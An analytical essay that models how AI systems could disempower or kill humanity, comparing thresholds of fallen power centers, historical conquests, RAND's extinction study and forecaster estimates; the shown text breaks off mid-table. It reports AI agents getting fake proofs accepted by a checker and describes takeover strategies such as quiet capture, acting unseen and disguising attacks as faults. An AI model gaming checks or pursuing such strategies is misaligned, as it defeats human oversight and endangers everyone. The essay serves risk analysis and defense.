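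Experiments show that some AI agents report others, but that reporting is not always enough. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. After the agents had solved 37 problems honestly, one found a way to get fake proofs accepted, and the trick helped clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 percent of the agents objected, for example by auditing the fakes or warning others, but they had no way to enforce the rules. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which bad behavior spread through a group of agents, with no evidence that any of them tried to report it.

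Buterin's argument is strongest if people act on these reports. A government that used several AI systems could give each a private way to contact human investigators with the authority to shut systems down. Otherwise, AI systems might notice one another's misbehavior but be unable to do anything about it.

### When an attack on one center warns the others

An attack can also make the remaining centers harder to defeat. If one government lost control of its computers, others could disconnect theirs, check that orders were genuine and send more submarines to sea. Engineers call this negative dependence, meaning that one failure makes another less likely.

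The AWS strikes are a real example. After the first zone in Bahrain failed in March, AWS began advising its customers there to move, and most had done so by the time the second failed in April. The second failure took the region offline but affected far fewer customers than it would have a month earlier.

In Vaid's experiments, early warnings reduced cheating. In teams whose record showed a cheat without saying whether the check had accepted it, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. A message from an honest agent reduced that to 12, and a second message reduced it to 2. The timing of the warning also mattered. In another experiment, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning if the record had no label on the cheat, compared with 82 percent if the check had already accepted it.

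Suppose that each of nine centers has a 50 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all nine would fail about 0.2 percent of the time. If the first center's failure warns the other eight and reduces their chances to 30 percent each, that figure falls to about 0.003 percent. A common cause that brought down all nine at once would remove this benefit, since nobody would have time to respond. If such an event had a 5 percent chance of happening, the total risk would still be about 5 percent.

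Warnings can be slow even when nobody is hiding the attack. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that AWS confirmed the drone strikes almost 36 hours after it first reported problems, having earlier said only that "objects" had hit its facilities. An AI system could do a lot of damage in 36 hours, and it might be able to make the first failures look like ordinary faults. Warnings therefore help most against attacks that are visible and spread slowly, and an AI system that understood this would try to act quickly and without being seen. It would also have to avoid practicing on a real target, and that lack of practice makes a simultaneous attack riskier for it.

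### Questions to ask about any two centers

An analyst can test a pair of centers by asking how much more likely the second would be to fail if the first already had. These questions help find the reasons:

- Could one attack, disaster or power failure reach both, and how long could each run on its own backups?
- Do they use the same cloud provider, software or AI model, and could one company change or shut down both systems?
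- If they use different AI models, has anyone tested whether those models miss the same threats?
- Can their AI systems exchange messages or read the same records?
- Would a single false report persuade both sets of leaders to stand down?
- Which suppliers or maintenance staff do they share, and how soon would each center need them?
- How would one learn that the other was under attack, and what could it do in the first hour?
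- If one is supposed to take over the other's work, has it ever done so, and would the law allow it?

Each answer should apply to a stated threat and period, since two centers may be independent in a war but linked in a software failure. The nine nuclear states form only 36 pairs, so an analyst could check them all. The world's militaries, of which there are about 174, form more than 15,000 pairs, so it would be more practical to group the militaries by the suppliers, networks and AI models they share. A military can belong to several groups. The analyst should start with the group that contains the most centers and could fail fastest.

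## Deciding how many centers would have to fall

After grouping centers of power by their shared weaknesses, an analyst still has to decide what number or share of them would have to fall for humanity to be disempowered. Arguments about AI takeover imply very different thresholds. Some imply that AI systems would have to defeat every center, because a single survivor with nuclear weapons or advanced AI could reverse the outcome. Others imply that they would have to defeat only the strongest few, because the rest would then submit. Defeating one center might also be enough, because the AI systems could use its resources against the others.

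### How much the threshold matters

Suppose that n centers each have a chance q of failing, and that they fail independently. The chance that at least k of them fail is:

P(at least k of n fail) = Σ C(n, j) × qʲ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j centers out of n. With nine centers and a q of 50 percent, there are 512 equally likely outcomes. All nine centers fail in one of them, or 0.2 percent. At least five fail in half of them, and at least one fails in 511.

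| What has to happen | q = 10% | q = 50% | q = 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All nine fail | one in a billion | 0.2% | 38.7% |
| At least five fail | 0.09% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Three particular centers fail | 0.1% | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| At least one fails | 61.3% | 99.8% | almost 100% |

The threshold matters most when the AI systems are weak. If q is 10 percent, the results range from one in a billion to 61 percent depending on the threshold, whereas even the strictest threshold gives 39 percent if q is 90 percent.

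An analyst who thinks the strongest few centers are decisive should name them, because the choice of centers affects the estimate. When q is 50 percent, the chance that three particular centers all fail is 12.5 percent, but the chance that at least three of the nine fail is 91 percent.

Shared weaknesses also matter more if every center has to fall than if a majority is enough. At a q of 50 percent, a 5 percent chance of a common cause that disables every center accounts for almost all of the risk of losing all nine. It raises the chance of losing at least five only from 50 to 52.5 percent, so that estimate depends mostly on how strong each center is.

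### Whether one survivor could reverse a takeover

The best argument that every center would have to fall is that disempowerment has to last. By Bales's standard, humanity keeps its influence over civilization if even one human dictator still shapes it. A surviving nuclear state could threaten the power plants and data centers that the AI systems need. A surviving group of AI developers with chips and electricity could build a rival AI, which Soares thinks a superintelligence would have most reason to fear. Either survivor would also give people elsewhere a reason to keep resisting.

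But reversing a takeover is much harder than surviving one. The British submarine on patrol carries about 40 warheads, and the world probably has hundreds of large AI data centers, so the submarine's commander could do terrible damage and still leave most of the AI systems running. A surviving China would have about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, while its opponent might control most of the rest and be adding to it. China's chances would probably be best in the first months.

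A simple extension of the formula allows for survivors that might fail. Let v be the chance that a surviving center manages to reverse the takeover. Each center then saves humanity with probability (1 − q) × v, so if the centers' attempts are independent:

P(nobody reverses the takeover) = (1 − (1 − q) × v)ⁿ

With nine centers and a q of 50 percent, this gives 0.2 percent if every survivor is certain to succeed, 7.5 percent if each has an even chance, and 39 percent if each has a 20 percent chance. The true figure would be higher if the survivors' attempts tended to fail together, as they would against a very capable AI system.

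It is therefore more accurate to say that a misaligned AI would have to overcome every center able to reverse its takeover. There might be many such centers if the AI had only a few stolen servers, and none if it had been running the world's industry for ten years.

### Whether the rest would submit

The United States, China and Russia together account for just over half of the world's military spending and have most of its nuclear warheads and AI computing power. If AI systems controlled all three governments, each of the other governments might be willing to fight them if the rest did, but not alone.

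Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you." A would-be ruler has to convince people that everyone else is going to obey, and each victory makes that more believable. Enemies may then change sides, sometimes without a battle. On this view, others could submit quickly once the leading powers had fallen.

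The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, replied to the RAND study that Vermeer described in Scientific American. It gave the Netherlands in 1940 as an example of how few deaths a surrender may require. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam on May 14, or about one in 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants, and the Netherlands then surrendered.

The bombing was only part of the reason the Dutch surrendered. Germany had invaded four days earlier with about 750,000 soldiers against 280,000 Dutch ones, and more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died. In his surrender order, reproduced in Osprey Publishing's *Sunday Photo the Dutch Surrender to Germany*, General Henri Winkelman cited the bombing of Rotterdam and a threat to Utrecht, but also acknowledged that the enemy had "succeeded in breaking our resistance." According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Fall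 of Rotterdam*, Dutch authorities had agreed to negotiate a surrender before the bombs fell, and the German order to call off the raid arrived too late. Anne Frank House's *Germany bombs Rotterdam, the Netherlands surrenders* puts the deaths at about 850 and emphasizes that the German air force planned to bomb civilians to force a surrender. Both accounts fit the Observatory's main point that Germany did not need to kill most of the Dutch to control them. But a government that had not just lost a land campaign might have responded differently to the same bombing.

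The surrender also did not end the war. Dutch and French units in the province of Zeeland fought on until May 18, and British aircraft attacked German industry the day after the bombing of Rotterdam. The Dutch government went into exile, and in December 1941 it declared war on Japan. The occupation ended with Germany's defeat in May 1945, mainly because countries much stronger than the Netherlands had kept fighting.

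The order in which centers fall therefore matters. A weak country that surrenders while strong ones are still fighting may be free again in five years, but if the strong ones have already lost, nobody is left to liberate it. This supports the idea that the strongest few centers are decisive, though the Dutch case cannot show that the remaining countries would all submit. Some might hold out, as North Korea has for decades against much richer opponents. An AI system would also have to persuade governments that surrendering was safer than fighting. A government that expected the AI to kill its people anyway would have little reason to give up.

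### Whether one captured center could bring down the rest

Kokotajlo had earlier used three European conquests to argue that a small force can sometimes take over a large region without overwhelming technology.

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage and ruled the capital through him. When Spanish authorities sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs then drove him out of the capital. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, and won.
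- Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war. He captured the emperor at a meeting that was supposed to be peaceful, gave orders through him for months, and later ruled through other Inca leaders.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about 1,000 European soldiers. Some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

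In Mexico and Peru, the conquerors used what they had captured to take more. About 99 percent of Cortés's final army was local. Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors also had better diplomatic and strategic judgment, gained from earlier conquests, and that AI systems could have a similar advantage. The conflict might then be between two groups of people, one advised by AI, and the AI advisers could end up controlling the winning side.

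Suppose the first of nine centers has a 50 percent chance of falling. If its fall gives the AI systems enough resources to raise the chance for each of the other eight to 90 percent, all nine fall about 22 percent of the time. But the first loss would probably also warn the others and make them harder to defeat, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. A quiet capture favors the AI systems because they gain the resources without warning the other centers.

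Disease is the most common objection to using these conquests as evidence. Readers of the essay pointed to Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, which emphasizes the diseases Europeans brought to people without immunity. Smallpox killed an Inca emperor and much of his court a few years before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Mexico, smallpox spread after Cortés was driven from the capital and before he returned.

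Kokotajlo replied that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, that Cortés had made considerable progress before the disease became a problem, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. Even if an epidemic had killed 90 percent of the population, the survivors would have vastly outnumbered the Spanish. This reply underestimates how much an epidemic can damage a government. An army that has lost most of its commanders is weaker than an intact army of the same size, and people caring for the sick cannot easily fight or farm. The Inca case is therefore better evidence of what a small force can do to a state already in crisis than to a healthy one.

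A commenter on Kokotajlo's later talk raised another objection, citing *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* by the historian Matthew Restall: the Indigenous peoples of Mexico were not a single side. Many were hostile to one another and sought allies against their strongest neighbor. From their point of view, the war was partly a local rebellion in which the Spanish were useful. It is therefore misleading to describe the conquest as 500 men defeating several million. The objection also suggests that capturing one center was so valuable because others were willing to fight their neighbors.

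Afonso's conquests avoid the problem of disease, but he did not try to govern the surrounding empires. He wanted ports that would let Portugal control trade. That may be the closer comparison for some AI systems. A system that needed only chips, electricity and a way to protect them might seize a few essential sites and leave most governments in place. Whether this would disempower humanity depends on whether those governments could ever take the sites back.

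Kokotajlo is not a historian and acknowledges that three cases prove nothing about AI. Asked about failures at the talk, Kokotajlo recalled perhaps six to twelve expeditions that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and thought that early attempts to conquer India had probably failed too. The three cases show that capturing one center can sometimes be enough, but they don't show how often it is.

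### How centralized and decentralized societies fared

Cortés and Pizarro both captured rulers whom people were used to obeying. The Mapuche of southern Chile, whom the Spanish called Araucanians, had no such ruler, and they never had a capital or a single center of government. *Reflections on Araucanian/Mapuche Resilience, Independence, and Ethnomorphosis in Colonial (and Present-Day) Chile* (Dillehay, 2016) describes how they lived in scattered communities based on family descent, which joined into larger alliances under war leaders when they had to fight.

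In 1553 the Mapuche launched a coordinated attack that, according to Americas Quarterly, killed the Spanish governor and forced the Spanish to abandon all but one of their settlements in Mapuche territory. Spain recognized Mapuche independence in a treaty in 1641. The Mapuche resisted Spanish conquest for more than 250 years, whereas Cortés took the Aztec capital in about two. The Chilean army defeated the Mapuche only in the late 19th century.

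The Mapuche had no capital, but they were organized. Dillehay quotes the historian Padden's judgment that they centralized enough to resist successfully, but not so much that the Spanish could "defeat and usurp" their government. The war made their alliances larger and more permanent.

In *Indigenous Origins of Colonial Institutions* (2011), Arias and Girod looked for this pattern across 454 territories in the Americas. They rated each territory's government before colonization by how it organized labor and collected tribute. In the most hierarchical territories, rulers regularly drafted workers and sent tribute to an outside authority. In the least hierarchical, leaders depended on family ties and had no regular way to demand labor or tribute. Arias and Girod then measured the time from the first European expedition to the arrival of a colonial governor or mayor.

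| Hierarchy before colonization | Share of territories | Average years until colonial government |
|---|---:|---:|
| High | 28% | 22 |
| Medium | 60% | 89 |
| Low | 12% | 167 |

The pattern remained after they allowed for distance, area, elevation, latitude and natural resources. Each step up in hierarchy made settlement about 2.6 times as likely at any given time. They suggest two reasons. Rulers of hierarchical societies already collected a large share of what people produced, so colonists could take over a working system. People in those societies also found it harder to leave, whereas hunters and gatherers could often escape inland.

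These figures do not measure how long people fought. Colonists may have ignored a poor, thinly populated region for a century because they did not want it, and Arias and Girod had not yet been able to control for population. They also assume in their theory that colonists won every battle, so it cannot show whether hierarchical states were better at fighting.

Evidence from the rest of the world points the other way. Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman (2016), in *Who was colonized and when?*, found that societies with longer histories of farming and statehood, and with more advanced technology in 1500, were less likely to fall under Western European rule, and those that did tended to fall later. Their earlier working paper, *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (2012), covers 111 countries outside Europe, of which Western European powers colonized 92. The other 19 include China,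 Japan, Iran, Thailand and Turkey. In that version, the evidence is weaker for statehood than for farming, because only the age of farming still had a clear effect when the model included all three measures.

Ertan and colleagues explain the fall of the Aztecs and Incas, who had strong governments, by their lack of steel weapons and other important technologies. *Persistence or Reversal of Fortune?* (Foa 2017) reconciles the two patterns with a threshold. The most centralized states could resist colonization and modernize their defenses, while those just below that level were the most attractive targets. *The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood* (Hariri 2012) also connects early statehood to whether and how countries were colonized. Its abstract, which Blattman quotes, distinguishes countries strong enough to resist from others whose institutions were developed enough for colonizers to rule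 through them.

A strong central government therefore helps a society resist an attacker, but becomes a liability once the attacker can defeat or control it. Modern states are much more centralized than the Aztec empire was, and people in them often follow orders from people they have never met. If AI systems took control of such a government, they could inherit its tax offices, police and army. A federal state would be harder to take over this way if its provinces could recognize and refuse a false order.

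Decentralization has limits as well. The Mapuche kept their homeland but could not stop Spain from ruling most of South America. Communities that held out against AI systems might also stay free for centuries without influencing the rest of civilization. They would raise the number of centers that had to fall before AI systems controlled everyone, but might not raise the number that had to fall before humanity was disempowered.

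### Whether AI systems could win by numbers

All these conquests depended on capturing or persuading people. Holden Karnofsky argues on the blog Cold Takes that AI systems might instead defeat humanity by outnumbering it, even if each system were no more capable than a skilled person working remotely.

The argument relies on training an AI system taking far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system would take about 10³⁰ computer operations, and that running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ a second. The operations used for training would then be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more efficiently, so their numbers might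 soon reach billions.

The world already has much of the necessary hardware. By late 2025, customers had the equivalent of 15 million H100s, each of which can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power each AI system needs is right, those chips could run about 150 million such systems, about 108 million of them in the United States. On this argument, the share of the world's computing power that AI systems can use matters more than the number of governments they defeat, and controlling one country could give them most of that power.

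Karnofsky claims that such a population could defeat even the combined forces of the whole world, so the argument does not require people to be divided. It does depend on their failing to act together early, while the AI systems still need computers that people can switch off. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, where people can move quickly from peace to open conflict once they see a chance of winning. A commenter replied that people would also have a strong reason to unite once they saw a takeover coming, because it would be bad for almost everyone, but admitted that humanity has a mixed record of cooperating on global problems.

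The assumption about AI systems is stronger. Karnofsky starts by assuming that all AI systems, including those people rely on for help, coordinate against humanity. A balance of power between companies or countries would then offer no protection, because their AI systems would all be on the same side. In the comments, Karnofsky says it is unclear whether real systems would share goals, but thinks it reasonably likely if developers build them in very similar ways.

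If AI systems all cooperated, they would already be inside every center that used them, and there would be little point in counting those centers separately. If many remained loyal to people, or even stayed neutral, the defenders would have millions of AI workers too. An analyst should therefore decide what share of AI systems would join a takeover before using Karnofsky's numbers to set a threshold.

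### Choosing and stating a threshold

The number of centers that would have to fall depends on how much power the AI systems already have. If they have little computing power and few human allies, they would probably have to defeat every center that could shut them down. If they already run much of the economy and several armies, control of the leading states may be enough. One center is most likely to be enough if it has a large share of the world's computing power, if AI systems can capture it without damaging it, and if other governments do not notice. The United States has such a share and North Korea does not, so a threshold of one applies only to some centers.

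A useful threshold specifies which centers or resources are involved, whether AI systems must destroy them, capture them or merely stop people from using them, and how long control must last. One example is "AI systems control the US and Chinese governments and at least 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, and no remaining center regains control for humanity within 50 years." Another analyst could change any part they disagree with and recalculate.

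How long AI control has to last can change the answer as much as the number of centers. If people have a 1 percent chance each year of ending it, the chance that it lasts five years is 95 percent, but this falls to 61 percent for 50 years and 13 percent for 200 years. If the yearly chance of ending it is 0.1 percent, the chance that it lasts 200 years is 82 percent.

Human conquerors seldom secured their control quickly. The Spanish took about 40 years to gain full control of the Inca empire, and a commenter on Kokotajlo's talk dates the last Indigenous rebellion in Mexico to 1933. Another commenter noted that the Mongol empire grew to around 110 million people and then split in a war of succession within a generation. AI systems might avoid some of these problems because they do not age or need heirs, though copies that developed different goals could still turn on each other. Past empires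 therefore give us reason to doubt that an AI's early control would be permanent, but they are a poor basis for estimating how long it would last.

For disempowerment, the period should be at least as long as survivors would need to rebuild, which could be decades or centuries depending on what they still had. An analyst who can forecast only the next decade should describe the result as loss of control by a certain date, and estimate separately whether people could recover.

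Analysts who are unsure which threshold is right can give each one a probability. Suppose an analyst gives a 20 percent chance that all nine centers must fall, a 50 percent chance that three particular ones must, and a 30 percent chance that any one is enough. If the centers are independent and each has a 50 percent chance of falling (q), the combined chance of disempowerment is about 36 percent. More than four-fifths of that comes from the possibility that any one is enough. If the 30 percent instead applied to one particular center being enough, such as the United States, the total would fall to about 21 percent. In this example, the analyst would learn more by studying what AI systems could do with one captured state than by refining the count of the other eight.

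## Comparing the count with the reach needed to kill nearly everyone

An AI system could disempower humanity by controlling a few governments and most of the world's computing power, even if nearly everyone survived. Killing nearly everyone is a different task, because most people don't run anything an AI would need to control, and some live in places that are hard to reach. Many people who doubt that AI could cause extinction rely on this difference. Whether the difference makes killing harder than taking control depends mainly on whether the AI would need a separate effort to kill each group of people.

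Extinction would also disempower humanity, so it cannot be more likely than disempowerment as a whole. It is more useful to compare killing nearly everyone with taking lasting control while leaving most people alive.

### Targets, misses and time

An analyst can compare both aims by asking how many separate targets each involves, how many of them the AI systems could miss and still succeed, and how long the result would have to last.

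To take control, the AI systems would have to target organized centers of power, probably a few tens of them: the nuclear states, the strongest other militaries, the governments of countries where AI systems run, and the main AI and cloud companies. They would have to overcome every center able to reverse the takeover, but they could leave alone most other governments and almost every individual.

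To kill nearly everyone, the AI systems would have to reach about 8.2 billion people. Under the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors, they could miss only about one person in 1.6 million. At that rate, a country of 18 million people would have about 11 survivors.

A death rate close to 100 percent can still leave more people alive than the tournament's threshold. Vermeer points out in Scientific American that a hypothetical disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, over 160 times the threshold. A death rate of 99.9999 percent would still leave about 8,200.

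Once humanity was extinct, the AI systems would not have to do anything to keep it that way, whereas they would have to maintain control over living people for as long as those people could challenge it. A system that cared about the distant future might therefore see a reason to kill people even after it had won.

### What RAND found

In the RAND report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) studied whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then looked for a scenario that would prove this wrong.

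They examined nuclear war, disease and the deliberate heating of the planet. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their conclusions, which differ a good deal:

- **Nuclear war:** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. Even if it used every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive.
- **Disease:** They could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out. The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would still have to reach them.
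- **Deliberate heating:** They concluded that this was a true extinction threat and might disprove their hypothesis, although it was unclear what AI would contribute.

These results are less reassuring than the phrase "it wouldn't be that easy" in the magazine's subtitle. One of the three threats may have disproved the hypothesis, and another remained unresolved. Still, the team thought every scenario would be immensely difficult to carry out and none could happen by accident.

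They also identified four things an AI would need, and concluded that it would fail without all of them:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

Taking control requires less than killing nearly everyone. An AI would need some version of the second and third requirements, but it would not need to want anyone dead, since power is useful for many goals. It also would not have to operate without people at first, because they would still be alive to run the power plants and chip factories. That fourth requirement is probably the hardest to meet at present. The RAND team expected that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down.

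The study covers only three known threats, a narrower scope than its title suggests, and a very capable AI might find others. The Existential Risk Observatory also objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI could take over with two of the four capabilities, acquire the others afterwards, and then cause extinction by any means and over any period. RAND's findings therefore apply best to an AI that has to kill everyone while people still run the world.

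### What forecasters expected

The 2022 tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, report the median forecasts for AI by 2100:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI kills more than 10 percent of humans within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
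| AI reduces the population below 5,000 | 0.38% | 3% |

Both groups thought extinction much less likely than a catastrophe that left survivors. The superforecasters' figure for extinction is less than a fifth of their figure for catastrophe, and the experts' is a quarter. These ratios are rough because the middle forecaster may differ between the two questions.

Neither question was about control, so a takeover that killed 1 percent of humanity and permanently disempowered the rest would have counted as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction. The forecasts are evidence of how much harder it is to kill everyone than to kill many people, but they provide little evidence of how hard either is compared with taking power.

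The teams' written arguments are more useful for that comparison. Several teams emphasized the effort needed to find and kill people in remote places. One noted that about two million people live in the Sahara. Another expected an AI at war with humanity to have no more reason to hunt remote villagers than to exterminate raccoons. But some forecasters thought an advanced AI could develop technologies nobody had yet considered, which would make today's logistical obstacles a poor guide.

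One team argued that armies would attack an AI while it was still trying to secure mines, robot factories and chip supply chains. Organized centers therefore help prevent extinction as well as disempowerment. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg) describes three layers of defense: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and surviving it if it does. Governments and companies would do most of the preventing and responding, while dispersed populations matter most for survival. An AI that tried to kill people slowly and visibly would have to get past all three layers.

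The numbers deserve limited trust. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up on the questions that have since been resolved, found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. This is a good reason to doubt their forecasts of when AI would become dangerous, but it has less bearing on their arguments about how hard it would be to find everyone.

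The follow-up also found no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on extinction, so track records don't yet show whether 0.38 or 3 percent is closer. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views through discussion over four months, even though the organizers paid people for persuasive arguments.

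The wording of a question can matter more than any of this. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cited a survey in which members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities, but nobody had tested them. Even a fraction of that effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups.

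### Whether scattered groups would survive

Some simple arithmetic shows why dispersal could protect the species. Suppose that 200 isolated groups each have a chance s of surviving, and that their fates are independent. Then:

P(all 200 groups die) = (1 − s)²⁰⁰

| Each group's chance of surviving (s) | Chance that all 200 die |
|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 82% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 5% | 0.004% |

If each of 200 isolated groups independently has a 1 percent chance of surviving, there is about an 87 percent chance that at least one survives. If each has a 5 percent chance, the probability that they all die is about 1 in 28,000. Two hundred is a realistic number, since Survival International counts at least 196 uncontacted groups, and many other communities are nearly as remote.

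Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, gives a similar example with 8 million survivors of a global catastrophe, assuming that each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If the survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, the chance that every group dies out is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 the chance is 45 percent, and with eight groups of a million it is 92 percent. Rodriguez doubts that groups of 100,000 or a million would be so fragile, but the example shows that the number of separate groups can matter more than the number of people in them.

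Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than survival when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. On that view, the 800,000 people left by Vermeer's hypothetical disease would probably avoid extinction, and it was reasonable for the tournament to count fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. But Rodriguez was considering disasters such as nuclear winter, after which leftover food and tools would give survivors time to learn to farm and no enemy would keep looking for them.

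Changing the definition of extinction can reverse the result. One tournament team estimated the total uncontacted population at about 10,000, or roughly 50 people in each of Survival International's 196 groups. If nobody else were alive, about half of the groups would have to survive to keep the population at 5,000. If each group had a 5 percent chance of surviving, around ten groups would survive on average, with about 500 people in total. This would almost certainly have counted as extinction in the tournament and as survival for Vermeer's team.

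Independence is a doubtful assumption even for people who have no contact with one another. The Associated Press's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (2025) reports that uncontacted groups live mainly in the countries that share the Amazon rainforest, and that roads, miners and drug traffickers are getting closer to them. A drought or disease that reached one group could reach many others.

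An AI system's choices could make the groups' survival much more strongly correlated. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the AI ignores remote people, in which case each group has an even chance of surviving, and a 90 percent chance that it hunts down and kills them all. Each group's chance of surviving is still 5 percent, but the chance that all 200 die is now about 90 percent, compared with 0.004 percent if their survival were independent. In this case, the analyst would learn much more by investigating whether the AI would look for the groups than by finding another 200 of them.

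### When one cause could reach everyone

Some causes of death would not require an AI to deal with each group separately, although the argument that killing is harder has so far assumed that it would have to. A disease can spread from person to person without further effort, and a change in the global climate affects every continent. The AI might then need far fewer separate efforts than there are governments or villages, and a count of organizations would overstate how much harder killing was.

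Suppose an AI must succeed against 30 centers of power to take control, and has an independent 90 percent chance against each. Its chance of succeeding against all 30 is about 4 percent. If it had a 10 percent chance of killing nearly everyone with a single cause that spread by itself, killing would be more likely to succeed than taking control, even with billions of targets. These figures are invented, and a weakness shared by all 30 centers could reverse the result. The example shows why an analyst should compare the number of separate efforts each aim would take, instead of comparing 30 centers with 8.2 billion people.

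RAND's findings suggest that this objection has limits. Once communities cut themselves off, a disease no longer spreads between them on its own, and the AI would need a separate effort to reach each one. Isolation would not protect them from a hotter planet, but heating would take time, and governments that noticed its cause could try to stop it. In both cases the AI would also have to survive without the people who kept it running.

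An AI in control of the world might not need to target anyone. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that the AI's industry could keep growing until it covered much of the Earth with power plants, factories and data centers, or heated the surface beyond what people could bear. A remote village would be no safer than a city, since the AI would be changing the whole planet.

This seems to contradict RAND's conclusion that extinction is implausible unless someone intends it, but the two consider different times. RAND asked what an AI could do while governments still worked and people would notice a dangerous change and object. The explainer assumes that nobody is left who could stop the AI. Under that assumption, most of the difficulty is in taking control, and extinction could follow from the AI's indifference.

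### How many people might die after a takeover

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates that if misaligned AI systems took over, about 50 percent of people would die in expectation, with about a 25 percent chance of extinction. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that works on AI safety. The estimate counts extinction as the death of literally everyone within 300 years, which is stricter than the tournament's definition. Greenblatt describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, but they divide the question usefully into three causes:

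| Cause of death | Chance that it causes extinction |
|---|---:|
| The AI systems' industry makes the Earth unlivable or displaces people | 15% |
| The AI systems kill people to gain or keep power | 5% |
| The AI systems want people dead, or want to change them beyond recognition | 4% |

Together these come to about 25 percent. Greenblatt expects about 35 percent of people to die in the remaining cases, which brings the total to around half.

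The estimate for industry is as low as 15 percent because keeping people alive would take very little from a system with access to the resources of space. Greenblatt thinks it would delay the AI systems' expansion by less than a year, probably less than a month, and deprive them of well under a billionth of everything they could eventually use. Even a slight preference for human survival could then be enough, and Greenblatt puts the chance that they would have at least that at around 85 percent. The preference might come from training, or from a deal with other powerful beings who cared about humans.

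A commenter on the notes accepted this reasoning but gave no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that AI systems would care about people even a little. The commenter argued that if developers could make an AI value people for their own sake, they could probably have prevented the takeover as well. Whether AI systems would care is the main disagreement about deaths from industry, because the commenter shares the notes' view that AI systems with complete power and no reason to spare people would kill them.

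A slight preference for sparing people would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover itself, when acting on it could make the AI systems lose. Greenblatt therefore expects that a weaker AI might kill more people than a stronger one. A system with an overwhelming advantage could disarm its opponents and leave them alive, but one that was only slightly ahead would be less sure of winning without mass killing, and any survivors would remain a threat to it. Failed takeover attempts by other AI systems could add to the deaths.

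But weakness also makes killing riskier for the AI. An AI barely strong enough to win probably still needs human workers and may want human allies. The most dangerous AI may be one between these extremes, which can do without most people but cannot yet control them securely.

Another critic of these estimates thinks the most likely outcomes are very few deaths or extinction. If people saw an AI's industry about to make the planet unlivable, they would fight back, and the AI would either lose or have to remove the threat completely. Hospitals, power grids and armies can also hold deaths down for a while and then fail suddenly, leaving everyone who depended on them exposed. The critic gives a 63 percent chance that superintelligent AI kills less than 1 percent of people, a 29 percent chance of extinction or a tiny remnant living in captivity, and an 8 percent chance of anything in between.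 If an AI does take over, these estimates imply an expected death toll of about 89 percent of people.

The critic compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The comparison is weakest for isolated people, because passengers share one aircraft, whereas a village that grows its own food does not depend on a distant hospital or power grid. The comparison is stronger if the AI systems decide to exterminate people, since that decision would put every village in danger at once.

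This dispute affects estimates of deaths more than estimates of disempowerment. If the chance of takeover is 10 percent, Greenblatt's estimate implies an expected death toll from takeover of 5 percent of humanity, and the critic's implies nearly 9 percent. The chance that humanity loses control to AI systems is 10 percent in both cases.

### Which aim is harder

Killing nearly everyone is harder than taking control under some assumptions but not others:

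| Assumption | Harder aim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
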